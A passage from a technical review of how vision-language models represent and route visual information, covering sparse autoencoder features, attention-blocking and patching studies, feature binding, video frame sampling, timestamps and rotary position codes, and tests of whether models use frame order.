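Sparse autoencoders also split a vector into directions, called features, but there can be far more of them than there are numbers in the vector, and only a few are active at a time. Each feature has an activation fᵢ, which is zero unless the vector x points sufficiently in a learned direction wᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The second line rebuilds the vector from the active features, where dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes and b and cᵢ are learned constants. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activation, so it favours rebuilding each vector from few features.

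In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on vectors from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and other languages, and also to pictures of the bridge. The autoencoders were trained only on text data, so they could not have learned this link from captioned pictures. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum during a text conversation, the model described itself as the bridge.

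The evidence for pictures consists of selected examples and includes no measurement of how reliably such features respond to images. The autoencoders also missed a lot. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. So the model may represent a visual detail even when no feature for it is active.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on how later Claude models, up to Sonnet 4.5, represent pictures made of text. It describes a feature that responds to written descriptions of eyes, to the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, and to circles that stand for eyes in drawing code. An @ sign activated the feature when it appeared below the lines of a forehead, but not on its own. The models received these drawings as ordinary text tokens, so the results show that a description and a drawing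 can activate the same feature, but they don't show how Claude represents photographs.

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected vision encoders to unchanged open-weight language models and tested how well autoencoders trained on text could rebuild the vectors of image tokens. The autoencoders rebuilt them well only in the last layers of Gemma 2, and not at any layer of Llama 3.1.

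That seems to conflict with LatentLens, which found readable matches throughout the closely related Llama 3. But a LatentLens match requires only a text vector in a roughly similar direction, whereas an autoencoder has to rebuild the whole vector, including its length. In Llama 3, image vectors were often far longer than text vectors, which may explain much of the difference.

Kravets and colleagues then added the rebuilding error to the connector's training loss:

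L = L_text + mean ‖SAE(h) − h‖²

L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, and SAE(h) is the vector that the autoencoder rebuilds from h. With this addition, image tokens fitted the text features from the first layer in both model families. In one Gemma model, the most active features matched something in the picture about three times as often as before. This shows that image tokens can share features with text when they are trained to, but it doesn't show that they do so in ordinary models.

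A label can correctly describe what a token's vector contains without describing what its patch shows. For example, a token from the background could activate the feature for "cat" because there was a cat elsewhere in the picture. In the same Gemma model, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the box around that object 93% of the time with a DINOv2 encoder, but only 20% of the time with CLIP.

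## How does information from the image reach the answer?

The model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. That vector starts as the embedding of an ordinary text token, such as a colon, so any information about the image must reach it through attention. This information can come directly from the image tokens or indirectly through the question's tokens. Researchers find out which attention links matter by blocking them.

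### Blocking attention, step by step

Take a photograph with a door in it and the question "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The model reads the image tokens, then the question, and answers "Wood". In each layer, a position weights the earlier positions by their match scores. Blocking adds a number M to each score:

weights = softmax(q·k/√d + M)

M is −∞ for every link the researcher wants to block and 0 for all others. Suppose the last position has a score of 2 for a patch of the door, 1 for the word "door" and 0 for itself. Its weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the link to the patch changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

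The researcher blocks the link in a window of neighbouring layers, runs the model and compares the probability of "Wood" before (p₁) and after (p₂):

change = 100 × (p₂ − p₁)/p₁

A fall from 0.90 to 0.63 is a relative change of −30%. Repeating the test with the window moved to successively higher layers shows at which layers the link matters.

When one link is blocked, the same information can still arrive by another path. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes how, when researchers block the last position from attending to the question, the question's content can still reach it through the punctuation and instructions in between. A small drop after blocking a link therefore doesn't show that the model could answer without the information.

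### From the picture to the question to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this method to four LLaVA models and about 5,500 questions of six types, including the one about the door. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

| Blocked link | Layers | Change in the answer's probability |
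|---|---|---|
| Image to question | 0 to 4 | about −60% on average |
| Image to question | around 10 | about −21% on average for four types, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | middle | up to about −30% |
| Image to last position | any | close to zero for most types |

The researchers then blocked the question from either the patches that contained the objects it mentioned or all the other patches. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the later one. In the example, the question's words would first receive general information about the scene, then about the door. The last position would get the combined result from those words in the middle layers. By about halfway through the stack, the model's output matrix already gives the lower-case answer a probability of 20 to 70%, and later layers capitalise it.

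The early stage is harder to interpret than the later one. Most patches lie outside the door, so blocking them removes far more of the input and may disturb the model in ways that have little to do with a general impression of the scene.

### Evidence for a direct route

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found signs that the last position reads image tokens directly. To find where the information about an object is, they first replaced some of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other pictures. They used photographs in which the object covered about 2 to 4% of the area. To exclude objects that the model could guess from the surroundings, they used only photographs in which the model failed to identify the object once noise covered it.

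| Tokens replaced | Average number | Object missing from description | Wrong answer to a question about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 87% |
| Tokens rated most important by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% |

The information is therefore concentrated around the object's place in the picture, but it extends into neighbouring tokens, probably because the encoder mixes patches.

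Neo and colleagues then blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and those next to them. This direct link did matter for naming an object. On 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", the model kept 67% of its correct answers when they blocked the link in all layers, and 82% when they blocked it only in layers 15 to 24.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found both routes in the 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 when they asked it to describe photographs. They compared the objects in each description with those in the model's normal description using F1, a score that combines the share of mentioned objects that were right with the share of original objects that remained. The automatic judge was imperfect, so even a nearly unaffected model scored only about 0.8.

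When the words of the answer had no access to the image tokens, F1 was 0.4. The model could still mention a cat in a sink, using image information that had reached the prompt's words "describe the image", but it left out the tap and the toothpaste. When the prompt's words had no access to the image tokens, F1 was 0. The model often replied that it couldn't see or describe images, so this intervention may have disrupted how it processed the request as well as its access to visual information.

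With access to the image only in layers 20 to 40 of 80, the model still scored 0.75 to 0.81. In the second half of that range, the attention from words naming an object peaked on or right next to the object 73% of the time. These words seem to collect fine detail from the relevant patches, while the prompt's words hold a rough summary.

### Newer models choose between two routes

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) explain much of this disagreement in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They tested Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 with activation patching, which can show what a model normally uses. They ran the same question on two pictures with different answers, then copied the vectors of the question's words from one run into the other at every layer. After the copying, the image tokens supported one answer and the vectors of the question's words supported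 the other. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B gave the answer supported by the words' vectors.

| Task | Drawings of coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 90% |

The model named objects by reading the image tokens directly, but it compared positions using image information that had passed through the question's words. The route for a single object's position depended on the picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a photograph the model may first have to find the object among others.

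The model also relied more on the question's words when the prompt listed the possible answers, even for naming objects. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list the options, as the door question does. They saw a direct flow, and only a slight one, in just one type, which asks open questions such as which part of the image the dog is in. The two studies are therefore more consistent with each other than their conclusions suggest.

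Blocking alone would have missed the direct route from the image tokens to the last position in Qwen3-VL-4B. When Salazar and colleagues blocked this route at every layer, accuracy at naming objects in photographs rose by 1.4 percentage points. The vectors for the question's words also contained the object's identity, and the model used those instead. When they replaced the photograph with random noise but inserted these vectors from the original run, the model still named 82% of the objects correctly. Blocking a link shows what a model can do without it, which may differ from what the model does when the link is available.

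The route through the words was harder to replace. Blocking the question from the image lowered scores by 34.9 points on relative positions in photographs and 18.3 on single positions, but only 2.7 on naming. The main results also held in Qwen3-VL models with up to 32 billion parameters, though only for single-word answers.

Judgments about safety also seem to take the indirect route. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on pairs of pictures. At least 92% of the difference between the verdicts remained when the last position had no direct access to the image, but only 24 to 56% remained when the text after the image had no direct access to it.

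All these routes depend on the order of the prompt. Each position draws only on earlier ones, so if the question comes before the image, its words can't take in anything from the image. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* reports that with this order the last position draws on the image, and its direct link to the question has no measurable effect. In a conversation, the words of an earlier question can carry visual information forward. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) found that these words help 14 models direct attention to the right part of the same image for later questions.

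### What the encoder supplies and the answer leaves out

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, solved the same tasks with an encoder's vectors alone and with a complete multimodal model. In one task, a picture has a marked point, and the model must choose the matching point among four in a second picture. For the encoder, the researchers simply chose the point whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to the marked one. They also gave the complete model a blank picture, to see how well it could guess. These are the accuracies with a DINOv2 encoder:

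| Task | Encoder's vectors | Complete model | Complete model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the nearer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

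The complete model did hardly any better with the picture than without it, and on two tasks it did worse. Yet comparing the image tokens' vectors worked about as well in most of the language model's layers as at its input, so the connector and the early layers hadn't destroyed the information. Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters in each case. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

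The comparison favours the encoder, though, because the researchers specified which patches to compare and how, while the complete model had to find the marked points, read their letters and work out what "corresponds" meant. Learned additions to the prompt brought little improvement, so poor wording is unlikely to explain the gap. But training the language model increased its attention to the marked points, which suggests finding them was part of the difficulty.

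Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, repeated the matching test on newer models and found that the gap depends on whether the thing to be matched has a name. A bicycle pedal has one, but the joint between two tubes of its frame has no common one. They also used familiar shapes such as stars, and randomly generated squiggles. Here are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would give 25%:

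| What to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Comparing image-token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

The last column uses whichever layer worked best, so its results are somewhat inflated, but the difference between stars and squiggles is still large. Written reasoning made the model worse at squiggles, apparently because it invented descriptions and then compared those. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Training them on the matching task itself worked even better, and it left their image tokens less similar to words than training with names did. So these models can learn to compare shapes without naming them, but ordinary training doesn't make them do it reliably.

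Similar gaps appear for simple geometry. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), a linear probe on the encoder's vectors solved tasks about touching circles and crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy, while the models often failed them. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), researchers could read the slant of a textured surface from the image tokens, but the model's answers clustered around a few values. For counting, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Pang and colleagues that places the bottleneck in turning internal vectors into number words. This would fit the example of the three-legged ostrich, where a probe could often find the right count although the model wrote the usual one.

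The language model can fail to use information the encoder supplies, but it can also compensate when the encoder supplies less. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, restricted attention in three models with CLIP encoders and found that the language model can make up for image tokens that carry less context than usual.

Another difficulty is that a model must recognise something in a picture before it can recall facts about it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many multimodal models recall facts less well from pictures than their underlying language models do from text. They suggest that recognition may happen too late, after the layers that normally retrieve such facts.

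### Keeping each colour with its own shape

A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. If a model only added up the features it found, it couldn't tell them apart:

red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

Linking each feature to the right object is called the binding problem. Separate image tokens help, because a red square's colour and corners appear at the same place. But to say what colour the square is, the model still has to get the colour only from that place.

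Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how information from the image reaches the answer in Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave it a picture of several objects and a caption that described all but one, such as "This is an image with a red square and a". In roughly layers 5 to 15, the model adds the described object's location to its representations of the words "red square". In layers 18 to 21, it uses this information at the last token to compute the remaining object's location. In layers 21 to 27, it copies the colour and shape from the image patches at that location to the last token.

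To test whether the model really looks objects up by position, Assouel and colleagues changed the keys of the image tokens, the vectors that determine which positions attract attention. They averaged the difference between the keys at places A and B over many pictures, then used it to swap the two:

D = average of (k_B − k_A)

k′_A = k_A + D and k′_B = k_B − D

The swap did not change the colours and shapes in the picture. When the researchers asked for the colour of the object at A, the intervention redirected the model to the colour of the object at B with a success score of 93 to 99%. It worked far less well before layer 21. In this model, the text supplies the location and the image tokens supply the colour, so a single answer can use both routes. The test used four simple shapes in a grid, and photographs may require more than this mechanism.

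### Why crowded scenes cause errors

A lookup by position can fail when several objects share features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models whether a picture contained a particular object. The models found a green circle among up to 50 red ones without error. But when the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they had to combine colour and shape to identify it. Their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

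The researchers measured this risk by counting "feature triplets", such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. In each triplet, one object shares its colour with the second and its shape with the third. If no two objects in a scene are identical, the number of triplets linked by a given object is the number of others with its colour multiplied by the number with its shape. With one of each there is one triplet, and with three of each there are nine, so the risk can grow much faster than the number of objects. When the models described scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes, they made the most errors in those with the most triplets.

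Assouel and colleagues' account suggests why. If the word "green" matches several objects, the model may retrieve the wrong position or a mixture of positions, and then read the wrong patches. They traced binding errors in Qwen2-VL to failures in these steps, and corrected some of the errors by intervening on the results of those steps.

The models that Campbell and colleagues tested are old, but *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes vision models as markedly worse than people at binding, especially when objects are cluttered or share features.

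One remedy is to handle the objects one at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri and Campbell, 2026) studies models that write down an object's coordinates before describing it. After fine-tuning to do this on new tasks, the models no longer made binding errors on those tasks and could handle new combinations of features. The errors therefore don't seem to come from a fixed limit of the design, at least for tasks where a model can be fine-tuned this way.

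## How is a video turned into frames, tokens and times?

A multimodal model receives a video as a series of still pictures. Software picks some of the frames, turns each one into image tokens much as it would a photograph, and usually adds information about when the frame occurred. Most frames never reach the model, so the selection limits the visual information available to it.

### One frame per second

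By default, Google's software for Gemini takes one frame from each second of video and adds a timestamp every second. According to the company's video guide, each frame becomes 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 otherwise. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, but the model receives only ten of them, as 660 or 2,580 tokens.

Google's media-resolution page lists 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at the high setting for both Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives the figures of 66 and 258 for models older than Gemini 3. On current models, the ten frames therefore take about 700 tokens by default or 2,800 at the high setting.

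Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives totals, including sound, of about 100 tokens per second at low resolution and 300 at high. Both pairs of figures (66 and 258, or 70 and 280) fit these totals, so a measurement is more useful for choosing between them. The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports that a 30-minute news broadcast took 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high. If the broadcast lasted exactly 30 minutes, high resolution used about 204 more tokens per second than low. That is closer to the second pair's difference of 210 than to the first pair's 192.

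A video frame gets far fewer tokens than a photograph. At 70 tokens per full-HD frame, each token covers an area equal to a 172-by-172-pixel square. The same frame sent as a picture gets up to 1,120 tokens, 16 times as many. Text that Gemini can read in a screenshot may therefore be illegible in a screen recording, and Google recommends the high setting for videos with dense text.

### What a half-second event leaves behind

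Suppose the software takes one frame per second, from 0 to 9 seconds, and a cat knocks a glass off a table between 3.2 and 3.7 seconds. The frame at 3 seconds shows the glass on the table, and the frame at 4 seconds shows broken glass on the floor. The model can infer that the glass fell, but no frame shows the cat touching it. If a warning light flashes during that half second instead, the frames before and after look the same, so the pictures contain no evidence of the flash.

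For an event that lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

P = min(1, d × f)

where f is the number of frames per second. At 1 fps, a half-second event has a 50% chance. At 2 fps, at least one frame always shows it, but a single frame doesn't reveal which way something moved. Two frames during the event are certain only from 4 fps.

Repeated movements cause the same problem as fine patterns in a shrunken image. If a person does one jumping jack per second, every frame taken at 1 fps shows the same stage of the movement, so the frames alone can't show how many jumping jacks the person did.

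Google warns that fast action may lose detail at the default sampling rate. Developers can raise the rate, and Google Cloud also suggests slowing the clip down. At a quarter of its normal speed, the ten-second clip lasts 40 seconds and yields 40 frames. The timestamps then refer to the slowed version, so the glass falls at 12.8 seconds and the user has to divide by four to get the original time.

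### Fixed rates, fixed numbers and separate images

Other systems use different rules. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, lists the settings its researchers used for several models. Here they are next to Gemini's default:

| System | Rule | Ten-second clip | Ten-minute video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1 fps | 10 frames | 600 frames |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 fps, at most 2,048 frames | 20 frames | 1,200 frames |
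| InternVL3.5 | 32 frames, evenly spaced | 32 frames | 32 frames |
| GPT-5 | 1 fps, as separate images | 10 images | 600 frames in 150 images |

If a model takes the same number of frames from every video, the frames are close together in short clips and far apart in long ones. InternVL3.5 received one frame every 19 seconds of the ten-minute video, so an event lasting half a second had about a 3% chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

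Qwen3-VL reaches its frame limit at about 17 minutes of video, but frame resolution starts to fall in shorter videos. The researchers limited the whole video to about 21 million pixels. If these were split evenly over the 120 frames of a one-minute clip, each frame would get about 175,000 pixels, or 8% of a full-HD frame.

For GPT-5, the researchers extracted the frames themselves and wrote the time before each one. They sent one frame per second from clips shorter than 50 seconds and 50 frames in total from clips of 50 to 80 seconds. For longer videos, they again sampled one frame per second but combined every four frames into one image, in a two-by-two grid. GPT-5 therefore received a frame every 1.6 seconds from a 79-second clip and every second from an 81-second clip, but each frame from the longer clip filled only a quarter of an image. Someone also has to extract the frames for Claude,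 which receives only the first frame of an animated image.

These rules are settings that researchers often change. *WIRE* (2026), a study of video models, notes that published Qwen3-VL results on one benchmark used 512 frames, twice as many as in its own comparison. Two scores for the same model on the same videos can therefore be based on different sets of frames.

### Order and written timestamps

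The simplest way to represent time is to put the frames in order in the token sequence. The order shows which frame came first but not how much time passed between frames. Ten frames taken one second apart are ordered the same way as ten taken one minute apart.

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the software puts a written timestamp, such as `<3.0 seconds>`, before each group of frames to mark its time in the video. The model reads the timestamp as ordinary text tokens. The training data gave some times in seconds and others in hours, minutes and seconds, so that the model would learn both formats.

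Another method lists all the frame times in one sentence at the start of the prompt. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how models locate events in videos, compared this with putting a timestamp before each frame. With the list, the model has to work out which time belongs to which frame, whereas it can copy a timestamp next to the frame into its answer.

A timestamp gives the time of the frame, though, not of the event. In the example with the glass, the frames only show that the event happened between 3 and 4 seconds. Google Cloud tells developers to write times in minutes and seconds for sampling rates up to 1 fps, and to add thousandths of a second for higher rates. The extra digits don't make an answer accurate to a thousandth of a second, because at 4 fps, for example, neighbouring frames are 250 thousandths of a second apart.

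### Position codes with a time axis

Models can also receive times as numbers that affect attention. The match score between a query and a key doesn't by itself depend on how far apart their tokens are. Most current language models therefore use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors. For one pair, the rotation is

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ cos α − x₂ sin α, x₁ sin α + x₂ cos α), where α = θp

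Here p is the token's position and θ is a fixed frequency that differs from pair to pair. After the rotation, the match score depends on the difference between the two tokens' angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens.

A text token has one position number. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) introduced a multimodal version, M-RoPE, that gives each token three: t for time, h for height and w for width. Each pair of numbers in the vector uses one of the three. In the notation of *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), slightly adapted, pair i rotates by

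αᵢ = θᵢ × p_a(i), where a(i) is t, h or w

For text, all three numbers are the same, so the method works like ordinary RoPE. All tokens of a photograph have the same t. In a video, t rises by one with each frame.

For example, a patch in row 2 and column 5 has the position (3, 2, 5) in frame 3 and (4, 2, 5) in frame 4. Only the pairs assigned to time rotate differently in the two frames. If such a pair starts as (1, 0) in both the query and the key, it adds cos(θ × gap) to the match score, where the gap is the number of frames between them:

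| Gap in frames | 0 | 1 | 10 | 31 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pair, θ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.540 | −0.999 | 1.000 |
| Slow pair, θ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.808 |

The fast pair gives nearly the same value for a gap of 63 frames as for no gap, because it turns almost a full circle over 63 frames. The slow pair gives different values for those two gaps but almost identical values for neighbouring frames, so a model needs both kinds of pair to handle both short and long gaps.

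The original M-RoPE lacked this balance. *VideoRoPE* (2025) describes a typical model with 64 pairs. M-RoPE assigned the 16 fastest pairs to time, so two distant moments could get nearly identical codes. VideoRoPE assigned the 16 slowest to time instead. Qwen3-VL mixes the three axes across all frequencies, and its developers report that this considerably improves how the model handles long videos.

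Developers must also choose what t measures. In Qwen2-VL it counts frames, so the t values of neighbouring frames differ by one whether the frames are half a second or a minute apart. Qwen2.5-VL ties t to clock time. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the gaps between values then let the model learn how fast time passes at different frame rates.

Qwen3-VL no longer ties t to clock time, for two reasons. Long videos led to very large and widely spaced values of t, which made the model worse at following such videos. Training also needed many examples at many different frame rates, which made the data expensive. The position codes still include a time axis, but the written timestamps now give the clock time.

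Models that also process sound still encode clock time in their position codes. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), each step of t represents 80 milliseconds. An hour of video therefore spans 45,000 steps but has only 7,200 frames when sampled at 2 fps, so the frames' t values are widely spaced. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes this spacing as a problem. Its model uses 160-millisecond steps and adds written timestamps.

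Not every model gets all three kinds of information. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the open-weight model PerceptionLM has no written timestamps and only ordinary RoPE, which numbers tokens in order. The model therefore gets the order of the frames but no direct information about clock time. Molmo2, another open-weight model, combines ordinary RoPE with written timestamps. Rahman's experiments also show that models differ in which signal they follow when the signals disagree.

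### Merging frames and compressing long videos

Neighbouring frames are usually so similar that giving each its own tokens is wasteful. Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames at the first step of its vision encoder, as *TimeLens* explains. In simplified form, for the same patch in frames a and b,

z = W_a x_a + W_b x_b

where x_a and x_b are the patch's colour values and W_a and W_b are learned matrices. If the two matrices were equal, swapping the frames would give the same z, and the vector couldn't show whether a ball moved left or right. Because training can make them different, z can keep some information about order. At 2 fps, each merged pair covers one second of video. Because the connector also joins patches in groups of four, one image token stands for four patches in two frames.

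A model can use fewer tokens by merging across frames, which loses detail in time, or within each frame, which loses detail in space. According to *WIRE*, Molmo2 and PerceptionLM combine neighbouring patches within each frame but keep every sampled frame.

Other methods remove or merge tokens after the encoder, for example where nothing has changed since the previous frame. The remaining tokens then need position numbers, and *VidToC* (2026) describes two options. If a method discards frames 4, 5 and 6 out of ten, it can keep the original numbers (1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10) or renumber the remaining frames from 1 to 7. After renumbering, the position codes no longer show that three frames are missing, but written timestamps still do because compression doesn't change them.

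With a fixed token budget, more frames mean less detail in each. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) proposes combining 128 low-resolution frames that cover the whole video with four or eight full-resolution frames. The low-resolution frames show roughly what happens and when, while the full-resolution frames can show details such as a sign or a face. Without any full-resolution frames, doubling the low-resolution frames from 128 to 256 raised the small Qwen3.5-4B's scores on three tests by about two to three points. But this also doubled the image tokens, so it doesn't show that extra frames are the best use of a fixed budget.

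Data in the video file can help determine where tokens should go. To save space, video formats store many frames as changes from other frames, so a moment when a lot changes usually takes more bits. LLaVA-OneVision-2 can use these bit counts to divide the video into groups, and motion data to decide which parts of the picture get tokens. *One Ranking, Any Budget* (2026) compares this with choosing frames according to the user's question. The two methods can favour different moments. For example, a slide that stays on screen for a minute takes few bits but may contain the answer.

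For very long videos or live streams, some systems keep a memory and update it as they go. Meng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Remember, Reason*, a survey of video models, write this as

m_t = F(m_{t−1}, z_t, q)

The new memory m_t depends on the previous memory, the current input z_t and the question q. If the user asks the question first, the system can keep the details needed to answer it. In a live stream, the question may come after the system has discarded those details.

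### When the model chooses what to load

All these methods prepare the video before the model starts to answer. Gao, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Video Intelligence* that most models process a video in a single pass and have little opportunity to go back and check something. A model with tools can return to the video, just as it can crop a photograph for a closer look.

Google introduced such a mode for Gemini on 1 September 2026. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a loop in which the model chooses which part of the video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to load frames, sound or a transcript. The software adds the result to the model's input, and the model can then answer or request more. In an example from Google's guide, a user asks for the three main arguments of a lecture. The model first looks through the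 transcript for the topics, then loads frames to check the slides.

This mode can find events that fixed sampling misses, but only if the model has a cue about where to look. If the transcript or a first look at the video suggests that something happened around 3 seconds, the model can load that moment again at a higher frame rate and detect the cat touching the glass.

Google reports savings of up to 88% of tokens. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives the figures from the company's charts for Gemini 3.7 Flash:

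| Test | Tokens per question, fixed sampling | Tokens per question, agentic | Accuracy, fixed sampling | Accuracy, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| 1H-VideoQA | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| LVBench | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The 88% saving applies to the two tests with long videos; the saving was 58% on Minerva, a test of complex reasoning. Google ran all the tests itself and compared the new mode only with sampling at 1 fps and low resolution. Accuracy rose on all three tests, even though the new mode left out most of the video.

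Costs fell by up to 66%, less than token counts did. PPC Land suggests this is because the model writes more reasoning while it searches, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Google warns that the search can delay answers about clips shorter than five minutes.

Some of the savings Google reports depend on the resolution used for comparison. The company says that an hour-long lecture might take 108,000 tokens instead of 1.08 million, a saving of 90%. The larger figure is based on the high-resolution rate of 300 tokens per second. At the default resolution, the lecture would take about 360,000 tokens, so using 108,000 would save 70%.

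The token counts also limit how much of a video the model can have seen. At the default settings, each second of frames and sound takes about 100 tokens, so 47,700 tokens cover about eight minutes. The count for fixed sampling on the same test covers more than an hour. A transcript takes far fewer tokens. At 150 words per minute, an hour of speech is 9,000 words, or roughly 11,000 to 15,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb. The model could therefore read everything a lecturer said and answer many questions without loading any frames.

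With fixed sampling at the default rate, the model's input includes one still picture from every second of the video. In the agentic mode, the model can load any part of the video, so it may examine some seconds more closely than fixed sampling allows and skip others completely. If the model doesn't mention a silent event in this mode, such as someone entering the room behind a lecturer, that is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Google recommends fixed sampling when every frame matters.

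The response includes a log with an entry for each request and each result, so users can check whether the model loaded anything. They may not be able to tell what it loaded. In Google's example, the entries have identifiers but no start or end times, and only the model's own summary mentions a transcript and frames. In one way of continuing a conversation, developers have to send these entries back with the next question. If they leave them out, the model loses access to the video without an error message and may still answer.

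## Do models use the order of the frames?

A model usually receives the frames of a video in order, but the answers to many questions about videos don't depend on that order. One frame of a pan on a stove is enough to tell that someone is cooking. To find out whether a model uses the order, researchers change or remove it and check whether the model's answer changes.

### One question, five controls

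In *What Happens When*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to put three events from a campfire video in order: someone lays out stones and pine needles (A), lights the needles (B) and looks at the ashes (C). It correctly answered A, B, C. When they swapped A and C in the video, it still answered A, B, C. It could have worked out that order from the descriptions alone, because people normally build a fire before they light it.

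Five controls can reveal this kind of shortcut:

| Control | What the model receives | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| No video | Only the question | A right answer needs no visual information |
| One frame | The question and a single frame | A right answer needs only one scene and general knowledge |
| Shuffled frames | All the frames in random order | A right answer doesn't need the order |
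| Reversed video | The frames from last to first | An unchanged answer is wrong if the question depends on direction |
| Paired videos | Two videos with the same content but different timing | Right answers for both require information about timing |

Ahn and colleagues rearranged the events in two sets of instructional videos with three to six events each. On one set, GPT-4o gave the exact order for 40.8% of the original videos and 2.1% of the rearranged ones. To see how often the familiar order was to blame, they took the videos that a model got right before the change and wrong after it, and calculated

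η = videos with the same answer both times / all such videos

For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, η was between 78% and 93%, so in most of these errors the models repeated the original order.

GPT-4o could follow the order of events when they didn't form a familiar sequence. The researchers joined unrelated clips, such as one of swimming and one of eating spaghetti, and asked for a list of the actions in order. GPT-4o got the whole list right for 80% of the videos with four clips, close to the 85% that people scored. With eight clips, it scored 52% and people scored 80%. Its campfire mistake therefore resembles the ostrich example, in which a model gave the usual number of legs even though its vectors often contained the true number.

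### Shuffled frames on ordinary benchmarks

Ahn and colleagues also shuffled the frames of videos from existing benchmarks and tested two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open-weight model from 2024. They report that both kept more than 82% of their original accuracy on nine benchmarks. They give detailed figures for eight of these, ranging from 82.7% on TVBench to 104.4% on LongVideoBench.

These percentages don't show how much of the models' ability depends on order, because a model that guessed every answer would keep 100% of its accuracy. The smaller LLaVA-OneVision scored 45.3% on TVBench and kept 84% of that, or about 38%. If guessing gives 33%, its lead over guessing fell by more than half, from 12 points to 5.

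The largest drops came on TVBench and TempCompass, which were designed to test understanding of time. On the other six benchmarks, the models kept at least 95% of their accuracy. High scores on those six are little evidence either way about whether a model can follow events.

### Paired videos that differ only in timing

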